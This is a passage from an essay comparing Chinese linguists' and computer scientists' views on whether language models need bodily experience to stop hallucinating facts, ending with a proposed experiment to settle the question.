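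Yuan Yulin (袁毓林, 2025), a linguist at the University of Macau, uses nearly the same image in *ChatGPT 等语言大模型到底做对了什么？* but draws the opposite conclusion. Yuan accepts that people and machines find different things hard, but compares a language model to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only shadows on a wall, and argues that the model can reconstruct an approximate world from the shadows. Yuan's examples are the words "table" and "hungry". People write about putting cups on tables, sitting round tables and bumping into them, and about what hungry people do and want, so a model can learn from text how people deal with objects and even with sensations.

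Yuan had thought otherwise two years before. In *人工智能大飞跃背景下的语言学理论思考* (2023), Yuan held that effective use of language must be embodied, and that the large models of the time were unsuitable as an interface for talking to robots.

Yuan seems to have the stronger argument about facts. A single shadow leaves the shape of an object open, but a hospital scanner reconstructs the inside of a body from many X-ray shadows taken at different angles, and the written record describes the world from a great many angles. Text even contains evidence of weight, such as when somebody writes that a table took two people to lift. Su seems to have the stronger argument about skills, because a description of how to tie a shoelace leaves out nearly everything the fingers do.

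Most hallucinations that trouble users are about facts. If a model invents a court case, experience handling cups and tables won't help it, but searching the court's records will. Su is right that a model needs something outside itself to correct it, and the Riemann proof is a good example. But those corrections came from Lean, which is software, so Claude didn't need a body to receive them.

Qiu Xipeng (邱锡鹏, 2026), a colleague of Zhang's and Su's at Fudan, takes a position between the two in *下一代AI缺的不是更多模态，而是理解情境*. Qiu thinks intelligence still depends on language, but that models understand real situations poorly. "It's fine" can comfort somebody or hide disappointment, and a listener can tell which from the tone, the occasion and what happened earlier. Qiu wants systems that gather this information and pass it to the model, much as coding tools now give a model access to files and test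 results. Some of this information might come from a body, but some might also come from a microphone and a record of the conversation.

Researchers could distinguish between these views by training two models on the same text, giving one of them a robot's experience as well, and counting how often each invents facts about things a robot never touches. Su's speech includes no such comparison, so its explanation of hallucination is still a conjecture.
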